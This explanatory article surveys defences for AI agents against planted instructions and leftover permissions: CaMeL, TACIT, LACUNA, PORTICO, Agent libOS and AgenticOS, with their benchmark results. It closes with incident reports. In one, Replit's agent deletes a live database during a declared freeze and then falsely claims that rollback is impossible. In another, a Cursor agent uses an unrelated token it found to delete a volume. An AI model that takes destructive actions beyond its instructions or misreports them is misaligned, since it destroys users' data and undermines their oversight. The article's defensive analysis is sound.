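The plan is itself a generated program. Splitting the work between two models also helps with privacy. The planning model can run in a company's data centre without receiving the user's emails. The second model has an easier job, so a small one on the user's own computer may be good enough.

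The drawback is that the planning model can't change its plan based on what an email or screen contains. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the method to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Plans for these agents had to allow for many possible situations in advance and averaged 213 lines of code and 41 actions, compared with 52 lines and 5 actions for simpler office tasks.

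### How many tasks CaMeL completes

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives CaMeL's completion rate as 67%. A later version of Debenedetti and colleagues' paper reports 77%, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

A later paper on a competing system, *SecureClaw* (2026), reports less favourable results from a rerun of CaMeL's published code. None of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but without attacks it completed only 29 of 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. The adapter used to connect CaMeL to the benchmark may account for part of the difference.

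Blocking every attack in AgentDojo is also less impressive than it used to be. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compares CaMeL with another system that tracks labels on 105 of the benchmark's attacks. None of the attacks succeeded against any of the models tested, even with the policies turned off. The stronger argument for CaMeL is therefore its design, which doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

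Kolluri and colleagues argue that completion rates also don't measure one benefit of labels. With labels, an agent has to ask the user only when an action breaks the policy, rather than before every action that matters. They counted the approvals that agents would need on the AgentDojo tasks the agents completed. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent needed about 48, the same agent with labels needed 32, and FIDES needed 19.

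Their own system, PRUDENTIA, gives the planning model the policy so that it can choose steps that comply. With o3-mini, it completed 59.1% of tasks without user approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for the ordinary agent. Users would have fewer prompts to read, but no real users took part, and the counts assume that a person would approve each request correctly.

### TACIT: leaks that don't compile

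CaMeL checks a program while it runs, whereas TACIT, a system by Odersky and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL, checks it beforehand. In TACIT, the model writes its code in Scala 3, a programming language with an experimental feature that tracks capabilities.

These capabilities are references to objects, as in E, the language of CapDesk's programs. In Scala, a function's type also records which capabilities the function uses. A type is a description that the compiler uses to check that the parts of a program fit together. If a function uses the network, its type includes the network. A function that uses no capabilities is "pure", which means it can compute a result but can't save, send or print anything.

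TACIT puts private data in a wrapper called `Classified`. A program can work on the contents only by giving the wrapper a pure function. In simplified form, part of the receipt program might look like this:

```scala
val bill = readClassified("receipts/hotel.txt")
bill.map(text => findTotal(text))      // accepted
bill.map(text => network.send(text))   // rejected
```

The second line calculates a total, which stays inside its own wrapper. The third line uses the network, so its function isn't pure. The compiler reports an error and none of the program runs, not even the correct lines.

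The agent's model, which runs in the cloud, never receives the contents either. If the program prints a wrapped bill, the user sees the text on her screen, but the model receives only `Classified(****)`. For jobs such as summarising, the program can pass the bill to a separate trusted model on the user's computer, and the summary comes back wrapped.

To email the PDF, the receipt program would need the system's builder to provide a function that accepts wrapped data and sends it to the accountant. The builder has to write that function correctly, because it takes private data out of the wrapper.

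Ordinary Scala has features that can hide a capability from the compiler, such as looking up functions by name while the program runs. TACIT compiles the model's code in a "safe mode" that forbids those features.

### TACIT's test results

Odersky and colleagues gave agents a project with a folder of secrets, including passwords and access keys. They combined 12 ordinary tasks with 10 planted instructions each, and added 11 requests in which the user asked for the secrets directly or pretended to be someone entitled to them. The table shows how often the agent's output contained no secrets.

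| Model | Kind of attack | Secrets wrapped | Secrets not wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Planted instructions (120 trials) | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Malicious requests (11 trials) | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Planted instructions (120 trials) | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Malicious requests (11 trials) | 100% | 27.3% |

Without the wrapper, the figures over all 131 trials were 98.5% for Sonnet and 91.6% for MiniMax. Eleven malicious requests are too few to measure either model precisely, but the results show how much protection by the model alone can vary. With the wrapper, code that leaks data won't compile, even if the model tries to help the attacker.

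Wrapping the secrets didn't reduce the number of ordinary tasks the agents completed. Sonnet completed 99.2% of them with wrapping and 83.3% without it. Odersky and colleagues suggest that their setup partly explains the difference, because Sonnet often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an attack.

They also tested whether writing Scala made agents worse at other work. On τ²-bench, which simulates airline and shop customer service, three models scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher in Scala than with ordinary tools. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, MiniMax fixed 41.7% in Scala and 43.3% with ordinary tools.

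The compiler rejected few programs in the customer service tests. Between 0.3% and 7.9% of the pieces of code needed another attempt, and most of those needed only one or two more. Checking a typical piece took less than a second. *What's in the Box* (2025) reports that capability tracking took under 15% of the compile time for Scala's standard library.

Under TACIT, a program can still produce the wrong total. It might also leak a little information through a covert channel, such as taking longer over some receipts than others. If it starts another program outside Scala, the types no longer apply, so Odersky and colleagues recommend using a sandbox as well.

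### LACUNA: filling a gap in a program

With LACUNA, a person writes the outer program and leaves gaps for a model to fill. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, built it at EPFL, and their group includes Odersky. Each gap comes with a request in ordinary language and a type for the answer, such as a number or a list of dates:

1. When the program reaches the gap, it sends the model the request, the type and the surrounding code.
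2. The model writes code to fill the gap. The code may contain further gaps.
3. The compiler checks the code as if a programmer had written it at that point.
4. If the code passes, it runs. If not, the model receives the errors and tries again, up to a set limit.

Rejected code has no effect. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a model's code subtracts 50 from a balance of 100 and then returns a sentence where the program expects a number. In many systems, the subtraction would happen before the error appeared, but in LACUNA the balance stays at 100. Likewise, if the model's code included a command to delete the user's receipts but returned the wrong kind of value, she would still have them. But the deletion would go ahead if the code returned the right kind of value and had permission to delete.

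With capability tracking on, the model can use only the capabilities available at the gap. LACUNA can also use TACIT's wrapper more flexibly. A trusted model on the user's computer can read a private document inside the wrapper and write new code to suit what it finds, and the compiler checks that this code is pure.

All of the about 400 tests of the type checks gave the expected result. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, LACUNA's best model answered 27.1% correctly. The compiler rejected 8.6% of the code, and agents needed 0.7 retries per question on average.

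On τ²-bench, LACUNA completed 76.0% of 392 tasks with DeepSeek V4 Flash, while an ordinary tool-calling agent completed 90.0%. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless describe LACUNA's result as "on par" with ordinary tool calling. The gap was smaller with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, with which LACUNA completed 29.1% and the ordinary agent 33.2%. The compiler rejected 89% of that model's code for the telecoms tasks, which stopped badly typed code from running, but the agent made little progress.

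Zhao and colleagues also tested LACUNA on AgentDojo. The table lists its results alongside those for CaMeL and TACIT. Each row covers about 950 attacks.

| Model and system | Banking tasks completed | Office | Messaging | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
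| Gemini 2.5 Pro, LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
| o4-mini, CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| o4-mini, TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
| o4-mini, LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

No system performs best in every case, and CaMeL's travel results depend heavily on the model. TACIT's one failure arguably should not count, because the agent booked the right hotel. It also quoted a review containing the attacker's recommendation, and the benchmark counted the mention of the recommended hotel's name as a successful attack.

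LACUNA's failures show that types enforce only the permissions a developer chose. If a task needs permission to send messages, an attacker may still be able to trick the model into sending the wrong one.

### A labelled policy for the receipt program

The receipt program could run in an interpreter like CaMeL's. The user chooses her Receipts folder and her accountant's address in the system's own dialogs, and the system labels her data:

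| Data | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant's address, as the user chose it | The user and the accountant | Yes |
| Photos in the Receipts folder | The user and the accountant | No, because anyone could have printed text on a receipt |
| Her other files | The user | No |
| Headings in the PDF | Anyone | Yes |
| Exchange rates from a website | Anyone | No |

The policy then has one rule for each kind of action:

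| Action | When the system allows it |
|---|---|
| Read a file | The file is in a folder the user granted |
| Save a file | The file is new and goes in the output folder, where it keeps its label |
| Change or delete a file | Never |
| Send a file | Every recipient may read the file, and the recipient's address is trusted |
| Contact the exchange-rate website | Anyone may read everything in the request |

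On an ordinary Friday, the system permits the transfer:

1. The program reads twelve photos. The user and the accountant may read all of them.
2. A model without tools extracts the amounts, which get the same label as the photos.
3. The program combines the photos, amounts and headings into a PDF. Its readers are the people allowed to read every part, so they are the user and the accountant.
4. The program asks to send the PDF to the accountant. She is among its readers and the user chose her address, so the system sends it.

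Now suppose the user granted her whole Documents folder, and a bug adds her passport scan to the PDF. Only she may read the scan:

{user, accountant} ∩ {user} = {user}

The accountant is no longer among the PDF's readers, so the system refuses to send it. It would refuse even if an instruction hidden in a web page had led the model to write the bug, because the interpreter attaches the labels and the program can't remove them. The system would also refuse to follow an instruction printed on a receipt to send the PDF to another address, because an address taken from a receipt is untrusted.

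This policy is stricter than that of Kolluri and colleagues, who let an action send data if either the recipient is permitted to read it or the decision to send it was based only on trusted information. Their rule is reasonable against planted instructions, but a program can also leak data by mistake. A bug in a plan based on the user's own request could meet the second condition and send the passport to someone who isn't permitted to read it. Requiring both conditions prevents this.

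The labels don't help if the user saved the passport scan in the Receipts folder, because the system tracks where data came from but doesn't recognise a passport.

The exchange-rate rule causes a different problem. To convert a hotel bill from euros, the program might send the amount to the website. The system blocks the request because the amount came from a receipt, even though sending this one number would probably do no harm. The program can instead download the whole table of exchange rates and do the conversion itself, so that its request contains nothing from her receipts.

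### Rules attached to data, enforced in hardware

The user's interpreter can't control the PDF after it reaches the accountant's computer. Komoroske proposes giving each piece of data its own rules, which other computers would also enforce. In the passage that Techdirt quotes, the rules for a photo might allow analysis on the device but forbid transmission, and the rules for an email might allow reading but not forwarding. He argues that this would resolve the conflict between private data, network access and unknown code, because the rules on the data would limit what the code could do with it.

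The proposal relies on secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that keep their code and data separate from the rest of the machine. An enclave can provide remote attestation, a cryptographic proof of which software is running inside it. The user's computer could check this proof before sending her receipts to a company's server, and refuse to send them if the server wasn't running the expected software.

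Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it behaves well. *Erebor*, by Zhang, Priolkar and colleagues, makes this point about confidential virtual machines, which protect a whole virtual machine in a similar way. The software inside receives the data and can deliberately disclose it. Komoroske's rules would therefore need an enforcer inside the enclave, such as CaMeL's interpreter. The attestation should identify that enforcer, because nobody could recognise the code of a program that a model had just written.

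A commenter on Techdirt objected to relying on the hardware at all. Somebody who has the machine can tamper with it, for example by disturbing its power supply at the right moment. An attacker can also exploit a bug in the enclave's software after the enclave has given its proof. The commenter pointed to SGX, Intel's enclave technology, which has a long history of security flaws. These objections rule out an absolute guarantee, but an enclave may still make it harder for a dishonest employee or an ordinary hacker to get the data.

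Chip makers usually hold the keys that make an enclave's proofs trustworthy, which gives a few companies power over what software other people's computers will accept. Techdirt likes Komoroske's idea but is cautious for this reason, and mentions the writer Cory Doctorow's warnings about such hardware. Another commenter worried that companies could use the hardware to search people's files for copyright violations.

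Enclaves add little for a program that stays on the user's own computer, because she already relies on her operating system. They matter more when her data goes to somebody else's server. Even then, they can't stop someone who is allowed to read a document from photographing the screen.

### Who writes the policy

Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's users have to write and maintain security policies. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies himself. Most people couldn't write the two tables for the receipt program and shouldn't have to.

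Much of the work is the same for every user. The maker of an operating system could write one rule for sending files and apply it to every generated program. The user would only have to say who may read a folder. TACIT's shared code is about 1,000 lines, and each new area, such as airline bookings, needs a few hundred more.

The rules still have to cover every detail that affects what an action does. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a system whose policy classifies each field of an action separately, such as the recipient, the file path and the approval status. The system rejects any field the policy doesn't mention. In 400 coding tasks, the system let no unauthorised action through, but the agent completed only 231 tasks safely.

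A policy can also miss information that no single message contains. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that makes one harmless request for each unit of a secret number. Every request passes the check, but the website's operator can count them. If the receipt program contacted a website once per receipt, the operator would learn how many receipts she had that week.

### When labels spread too far

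Labels can block useful work as they spread. *APPA* (2026) proves that, in its system, a task's label can only stay the same or become stricter. A program that reads one private file early may be unable to send anything for the rest of its run. Researchers call this label creep.

In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how sensitivity labels spread in groups of agents that pass information to each other. The simulation used random tasks made up of connected steps, some of which introduced sensitive data, and no AI model. Labels spread less when agents could contact each other directly than when everything passed through a central agent. With five agents and 20-step tasks in which four steps introduced sensitive data, using a central agent raised the share of steps labeled sensitive by about 5 percentage points.

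Giving the sensitive steps to particular agents also helped. Similarly, a builder could put the part of the receipt program that downloads exchange rates in a separate component that never sees a receipt. But Gregory and colleagues found that labels still spread in the best arrangement they tested, and concluded that a system also needs a way to relax labels.

### Exceptions to the rules

Declassification means relaxing a rule about who may read data. The receipt program might need it if the user wanted to publish her average monthly spending, since that figure comes from private receipts. Endorsement means marking untrusted data as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues describe an email that lists ten things to do, which the user can endorse once instead of approving each action.

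Endorsement and declassification both replace the automatic check with a person's judgement or a piece of trusted code. If the user endorses the email without noticing a planted instruction, the system will treat that instruction as her own. PRUDENTIA, by Kolluri and colleagues, allows endorsement but not general declassification. It asks the user about each transfer of private data, because whether to release the data depends on the situation.

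Narrow exceptions are safer than broad ones. Santos-Grueiro's system lets trusted code approve one value for one purpose. For example, the agent may use a file path from an error log to decide which file to repair, but not to choose which command to run. An exception for the user's spending could release only one rounded number a month. A rule that allowed "summaries of receipts" would be easier to write, but a summary can contain every purchase she made.

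## Agent libOS and revocable grants: permissions that end with the task

Labels limit where data may go, but they don't revoke a permission when a task ends. Suppose the user lets the receipt program read her bank statements once, to learn the names of the shops she uses. The permission is appropriate for that step, but if it stays in force, a bug in March could add the statements to the PDF, or an instruction printed on a receipt could get the program to read them again.

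Leftover authority is access that remains after the step it was meant for. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined eight coding agents and found that several keep a user's approvals after the task or session ends. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of work on long-running agents, found many ways to grant and check permissions but almost none to withdraw them or let them expire.

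An expiry time only partly solves the problem. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a permission can outlast its task or expire partway through it. Asking the user for approval more often tires her, and she may then choose "remember my approval", which leaves even more authority in place.

### A grant for one file and one kind of action

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, software that sits between a coding agent's model and its tools and withdraws permissions when a step ends. PORTICO follows a task contract written before the agent starts. The contract lists what the agent can use from the beginning, what it may request later, which events end those later permissions, and what is always forbidden.

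Each grant names a resource and an effect, such as reading one file or changing it. In Santos-Grueiro's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to a program, which means changing two files, `api.py` and `serialization.py`:

1. The agent starts with access to `api.py` and its tests.
2. It tries to read some packaging notes. The contract forbids this, so PORTICO refuses.
3. It requests access to `serialization.py`, which the contract allows. PORTICO creates one handle for reading the file and another for changing it, and the model can use them from its next turn.
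4. The agent edits the file.
5. The tests pass, and PORTICO withdraws both handles.
6. If the agent tries an old handle again, PORTICO refuses before anything happens.

The model still has the file's name and whatever it read there. But the tools for reading and writing accept only current handles, so the name alone doesn't give it access to the file.

PORTICO ignores the model's statement that a step is finished. It accepts only events from outside the model, such as the result of a test that PORTICO started, a signal from the software that runs the agent, or the user's decision to withdraw access. The reasons the model gives can point to a permission that the contract already allows, but they can't create a new one.

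Typed commands are harder to control, because one command can touch many files and connections. PORTICO tries to determine what each command would do. If it can't, it refuses the command or asks for approval. The agent still needs a sandbox, because PORTICO can't control actions that bypass it.

### What PORTICO removed, and what it cost

Santos-Grueiro tested PORTICO on 68 small artificial jobs, running each five times, and on 14 jobs in eight real Python projects. Most tests used Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model. For comparison, Santos-Grueiro built a version of PORTICO that gives the same grants at the same moments but never withdraws them.

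| Test | PORTICO | Grants never withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Reads a file again after the step has ended | 0 of 10 runs | 10 of 10 runs |
| Changes a file through an old handle, following a script | 0 of 6 cases | 6 of 6 cases |
| Misuses an old handle after a planted instruction to a real model | 0 of 6 cases | 6 of 6 cases |
| Completes the job, in extra tests on real projects | 31 of 42 | 42 of 42 |

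PORTICO removed all the leftover authority in these tests. This is expected of a working version, since the comparison version lacks only the step that withdraws the grants. The results confirm that the mechanism works, but they don't measure how often leftover authority causes harm in ordinary use.

The last row shows the drawback. Some contracts ended a grant too early or gave the agent no way to get it back, and sometimes the model didn't ask again. But in the main test, both versions completed all 14 real-project jobs.

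On the largest group of artificial jobs, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for an agent with a fixed list of permitted tools. About 8% of the runs with the fixed list went outside the contract, and none of PORTICO's did. Without later grants, PORTICO completed only 21% of the runs, so most of these jobs needed access the agent didn't have at the start.

In another group of jobs, the agent could reach tempting but forbidden files. It broke the contract in 86% of runs with a simple sandbox and in none with PORTICO. But the same contract determined both what PORTICO blocked and what the scoring software counted as a violation, so the zero depends on the contract being right.

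Each grant adds one model turn, because the handles appear only on the following turn. Santos-Grueiro didn't report this delay in seconds or measure how long people take to write a contract.

A home user won't write a list of permissions for every generated program. A model could draft the list, but *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark, AuthBench, in which coding agents often left out permissions a task needed and included unnecessary ones. The user is less likely to notice the unnecessary permissions, because the task still succeeds.

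The system should also tell the agent when it withdraws a permission. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tested agents whose permission changed partway through a task. When a GPT model had a tool for checking its permission, it used the tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and the number of tasks it completed without permission fell from 25 to 2. A notice reduced the number for Gemma, one of Google's open models, from 34 to 10, but because some unauthorized completions remained, the system should also enforce the change.

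### A tool that an agent writes for itself

PORTICO's contracts cover tools that exist before the job starts, but an agent can also write new tools. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for agents that work for long periods, start other agents and write their own tools. The runtime is a library operating system, which provides an operating system's services from inside an ordinary program.

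Suppose the agent that handles the user's receipts finds that many photos are sideways, and writes a tool to straighten them:

1. The agent writes the tool in TypeScript, a programming language, and registers it. Agent libOS stores the code and its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code does. It rejects code that imports other code.
2. The tool joins the agent's list of tools. Registering it adds no right to any existing file or service.
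3. The agent calls the tool, and Agent libOS starts it in Deno, a program that runs TypeScript.
4. The tool asks for a photo. It can do this only through a function called `libos.syscall`, which sends the request through the same checks as a request from a built-in tool.
5. Agent libOS checks that the agent has a capability for the photo, that the action is within the limits set for the task and the agent's budget, and that the user has given any approval the action needs. All of these conditions must hold.
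6. Before the tool saves the straightened photo, Agent libOS records what it is about to do. Afterwards it records the result.

A tool can use its agent's rights because capabilities belong to the agent's process, not to each tool. If the agent may send mail, a tool for straightening photos can try to send mail too. To prevent this, a builder could run the tool under a second agent that receives only the right to read and save photos. An agent can pass on some or all of its own rights, but no others.

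For some actions, the agent's capability requires the user to approve first. She can approve one exact action, and that approval works only once. Her approval can't replace a missing capability or let the agent exceed its task limits.

The records link the tool's request to the permission check, any approval and the outcome. They never count as permission, so a tool can't read a file today just because the log shows it read the file last week.

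Capabilities can have an expiry date or a maximum number of uses. If somebody restores an agent from a saved copy, permissions revoked after the copy was made stay revoked. If the computer crashes just after the agent may have sent the PDF, Agent libOS marks the result as unknown and doesn't automatically resend the file. This keeps the accountant from getting a duplicate, but the user may have to check whether the file arrived.

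### How Zhang tested Agent libOS

Zhang ran 33 tasks in which a script chose the actions instead of a model. Some of the scripts tried to gain access by writing tools, starting other agents or restoring saved ones. All 33 tasks succeeded. Agent libOS carried out 119 actions, none of them unauthorised, and refused nothing that the tasks allowed.

Three simpler designs each let through 20 unauthorised actions, but Zhang built them without most of the checks, so the comparison provides little evidence about other products. Zhang's tests of Agent libOS with one part removed at a time are more useful. Two unauthorised actions got through without the separation between agents' memories, and one got through without the limit on rights passed to copies of an agent. None got through without the approval check, so these tests provide no evidence that this check adds safety.

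Another 42 runs used a real model. Twelve covered software maintenance, a customer refund in a web browser, research, and data analysis. All twelve passed the safety and usefulness tests. The refund job included a planted instruction from a customer. The other 30 runs compared two ways of showing the model its tools. All 30 produced the right result, though four failed another requirement, such as ending properly.

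All 42 runs used the same model and settings. None of the jobs Zhang describes involves the model writing a new tool and then using it, so only the scripted tests cover that feature.

Agent libOS runs inside an ordinary Python program and relies on the computer's own operating system for isolation. Zhang hasn't proved that TypeScript code can't escape from Deno, and recommends containers or microVMs where stronger isolation is needed.

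### AgenticOS: intent and dangerous combinations

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgenticOS* that a sandbox isn't enough, because an agent can combine permitted actions into a harmful one. For example, it might fetch private data, have a model summarise it, write the summary into a document and upload the document.

AgenticOS is only a proposal. Zhao and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, call it a "conceptual architecture" and report no working version or tests.

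In AgenticOS, an agent needs a manifest before it starts. The manifest lists the documents the agent will read, where its results will go, which websites it will contact and which actions need a person's approval. AgenticOS then builds an environment that contains functions only for what the manifest lists. The environment has no general function for opening a file or a network connection.

AgenticOS would also look for paths that lead from sensitive data to an outgoing action, by analysing the code beforehand and labelling data while the agent runs. A person would have to approve any risky path.

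The receipt program would trigger this check because it reads private photos and sends a document made from them. The user would have to approve that combination for one folder and one accountant. If she later let the program read her calendar, the check should trigger again, because calendar entries could now reach the accountant too. A check on calendar access alone would miss this.

Zhao and colleagues describe the manifest as a check on intent, but AgenticOS would compare the agent's actions with the manifest, not with what the user wants. They say the agent submits the manifest, yet they assume in their security analysis that manifests come from a trusted source. If a model wrote the receipt program's manifest and wrongly included the calendar, AgenticOS would treat calendar access as intended. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that no system can work out the intent of arbitrary code.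 They would require a restricted language for riskier agents and approval for actions with outside effects.

Zhao and colleagues also treat new tools more strictly than Agent libOS does. An agent could help write a tool, but the tool would need a list of its permissions, an automatic code check, tests and a signature before any agent could use it. These checks make sense for a tool that thousands of people will share. But when one person wants a script within a minute, somebody or something has to approve it on the spot, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain who or what would do that for a home user.

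### When is a weekly job finished?

PORTICO, Agent libOS and AgenticOS all tie permissions to a task, so someone has to define when the task begins and ends. In coding, passing tests often signal that a task is finished, but PORTICO's failures on real projects show that this signal can be misleading.

When a receipt program runs every Friday for a year, the operating system can detect the end of each run because the program stops. But the job as a whole ends when the user changes accountants or closes her business, and there may be no signal of either event on the computer.

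The system can treat these separately by storing the user's long-term decision, giving the program fresh handles at the start of each run, and withdrawing them when the program stops. If a weekly run takes two minutes, the program has access for 104 minutes a year instead of 525,600. An attacker who takes over part of the program between runs has no active permissions to use, though a planted instruction that the program reads during a run can still do harm.

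Anthropic's desktop app already does part of this for AI agents. It starts a new session whenever a scheduled task is due, according to Anthropic's *desktop scheduled tasks*. Each task has its own permission mode, which the user sets when creating or editing it.

Permissions can last much longer than a session. According to Claude Almanac's *Scheduled Tasks*, an unofficial guide, "always allow" approvals carry over to later runs until the user revokes them. Rules in her general settings also apply, so a permission she gave for other work may cover the weekly job.

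Permissions also have to account for missed runs. If the computer was asleep on Friday, Anthropic's app runs the task once when the computer wakes, which might be on Saturday. A permission that worked only on Fridays would block this run, but a limit of one PDF a week would allow it.

The computer can't detect that the user has changed accountants, so it has to ask her now and then whether she still wants the job done. For thirty programs with two permissions each, asking about each permission once a year means about one question a week. That seems reasonable if each question shows the folder, the recipient and the date of the last run.

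### An edit halfway through the year

In June, the user asks for totals by shop, and a model rewrites the receipt program. The system has to decide whether the new version keeps the old permissions. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, compare several rules for agents that change, which would work like this for her program:

| Rule | Effect of the June edit |
|---|---|
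| Tie the permission to the exact code | Any edit ends it, even a corrected spelling |
| Tie it to the list of tools the program uses | The new version keeps it if the list is the same, however different the code |
| Give full access for the whole session | Every version keeps it while the session lasts |
| Ask before each action | The edit makes no difference, but the user has to answer every Friday |

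Zhang and Zhang propose a fixed limit that only the user can raise, together with a list of the kinds of change that a permission survives. If the June version also asks for her calendar, the system keeps only what falls within the limit:

{read receipts, read calendar, send to accountant} ∩ {read receipts, send to accountant} = {read receipts, send to accountant}

They prove that a changed agent can't exceed the limit if the system checks every action and correctly identifies its effects. They haven't tested the idea on real agents.

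The limit controls how much the new version can do, but it gives no reason to trust the new code. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) explains that a test of version 17 can remain valid and still not apply to version 18. One option it gives is to keep only the permissions whose supporting evidence still applies. The receipt program ran well on 26 Fridays, but that is evidence about the old code, and the June edit may have replaced most of it.

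How much this matters depends on how broad the permissions are. An edited Pneuma program could reasonably keep its permissions and need approval only for new ones. The same rule works for the receipt program if it can only read one folder and send one PDF a week to the accountant. But if the user had given it access to all her documents and an open network connection, its good record was the main reason to trust it, so the system should suspend its permissions until she approves them again or, better, narrows them.

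Some edits need extra care even when the permissions are narrow. If the new version requests access to more data, such as the calendar, the system should show what that access could be combined with. If the model read web pages or other untrusted text while editing, the system should hold the new version's first PDF until the user has checked it. She would notice missing receipts or a stray passport photo, but not code written to misbehave months later.

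The old version also has to lose its access when the new one starts. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to spend 100 units and produces two new versions of itself. If each inherits the full permission, together they can spend 200. Two versions of the receipt program could likewise both send a PDF on Friday, and the accountant might count the expenses twice.

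Zhu and Wang's system switches off the old version of an agent and activates the new one in a single step. If an agent splits into several versions, they share the original allowance. The system made the expected decision in all 32 test cases in each of two implementations. The test is small, but it covers crashes and attempts to reuse old permissions.

The same rules apply when a user restores an earlier version of a program. Suppose she changes accountants in August, finds a bug in September and restores the version from June. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) recommends recording which version of a grant authorised each action and checking whether anyone has revoked that grant. With such a check, the restored program runs its old code but can't use a revoked grant to send her receipts to her former accountant.

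## The Replit database deletion: damage done with valid permission

In July 2025 an AI coding agent deleted a company's live database after the founder had told it to change nothing. The agent already had permission to alter the database, so it didn't have to escape from a sandbox or reuse an old permission.

### Nine days with Replit

Replit is an online service whose AI agent builds and runs apps that people describe. Jason Lemkin used it to build an app for SaaStr, his online community for people who run software businesses. He recounts what happened on SaaStr's website, and Fortune (2025) reported it from his posts at the time:

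1. Over nine days and more than 100 hours, Lemkin worked on an app whose database held records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.
2. He declared a "code and action freeze" and gave the agent eleven warnings in capital letters.
3. During the freeze, some database queries came back empty, and the agent ran commands that deleted the live data.
4. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted acting without permission.
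5. It also told him that he couldn't roll the database back, because it had destroyed every version.
6. That was wrong. In a post reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that "the rollback did work".

He nearly lost the data because of the false answer. Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quotes, already described a rollback that covered database changes, but the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on this feature. People need a way to restore their data without having to ask the program that deleted it.

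heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that Lemkin called the app a demo with real data in it, and put his loss at about 100 hours of work. SaaStr gives a similar figure for the time he spent before the deletion, so it is unclear how much he had to redo.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within three days he announced that every app would have separate development and live databases, and that the agent would work only on the development database by default. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* explains that developers have to move changes into the live database themselves. Replit also improved its restore function, gave the agent access to the documentation and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Lemkin welcomed the changes but wrote that Replit still didn't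 enforce a freeze.

### A freeze that existed only as text

A permission check determines whether a program may change a database. Replit's agent had that permission before and during the freeze. The freeze was an instruction in a conversation, so it depended entirely on the model following it.

No permission system can determine whether the owner wants a permitted deletion. The same command that correctly deletes test records would be disastrous if run on customer records. But a system can enforce a freeze by removing write permission. If the agent had accessed the database through a forwarder, Lemkin could have blocked writes with one button instead of typing eleven warnings.

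Three narrower permissions would each have saved his data:

| Permission | When it suits the job | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Read the live database only | A freeze, or a program that only makes reports | The agent can still leak or misreport what it reads |
| Change a copy | Building and testing an app | Somebody may apply a bad change from the copy to the live data |
| Add records, but not change or delete them | A finished program that collects data | The agent can add false records |

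The risk in the last row is real, as the agent also faked data, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The permission to add records would also have to exclude commands that remove whole tables, since an agent could otherwise delete every record without deleting any individually.

For Lemkin, a copy would have been the best choice, because the agent could have kept working. The receipt program is closer to the last row, because it needs to add one PDF a week and never has to change an old one.

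### Two losses in 2026

In February 2026 Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind his online courses while watching an AI agent, Claude Code, work. Fortune (2026) attributes the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev was using the agent with Terraform, which creates and removes cloud servers according to a file that lists what exists. As he explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, he had left the file on his old computer, so Terraform found no record of the existing servers and began creating them again. He cancelled the command after it had made some duplicates.

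Grigorev asked Claude to delete only the duplicates and copied the old file to the new laptop. Claude replaced the current file with the old one, which listed the real servers. It then proposed `terraform destroy`, which removes everything listed in the file. Grigorev assumed that the file listed only duplicates and let the command run. The command deleted two and a half years of coursework and every snapshot he could see. Amazon, which hosted the database, found another snapshot and restored it 24 hours later.

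Unlike Lemkin, Grigorev had a chance to stop the command, but he approved it because he was mistaken about what it would remove. People approve most requests, so a request to delete something has to name what will be deleted. A request that read "Delete the course database, with 1.9 million answers" might have stopped him. He now reviews Terraform's plan and runs the commands himself.

On 24 April an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Its founder described the deletion in a post the next day (Crane, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*). The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test version when it ran into a login problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. The volume held the live database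 and its backups. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could delete data. His project also had written rules against destructive commands, but they failed to prevent the deletion, as Lemkin's warnings had in the Replit case.

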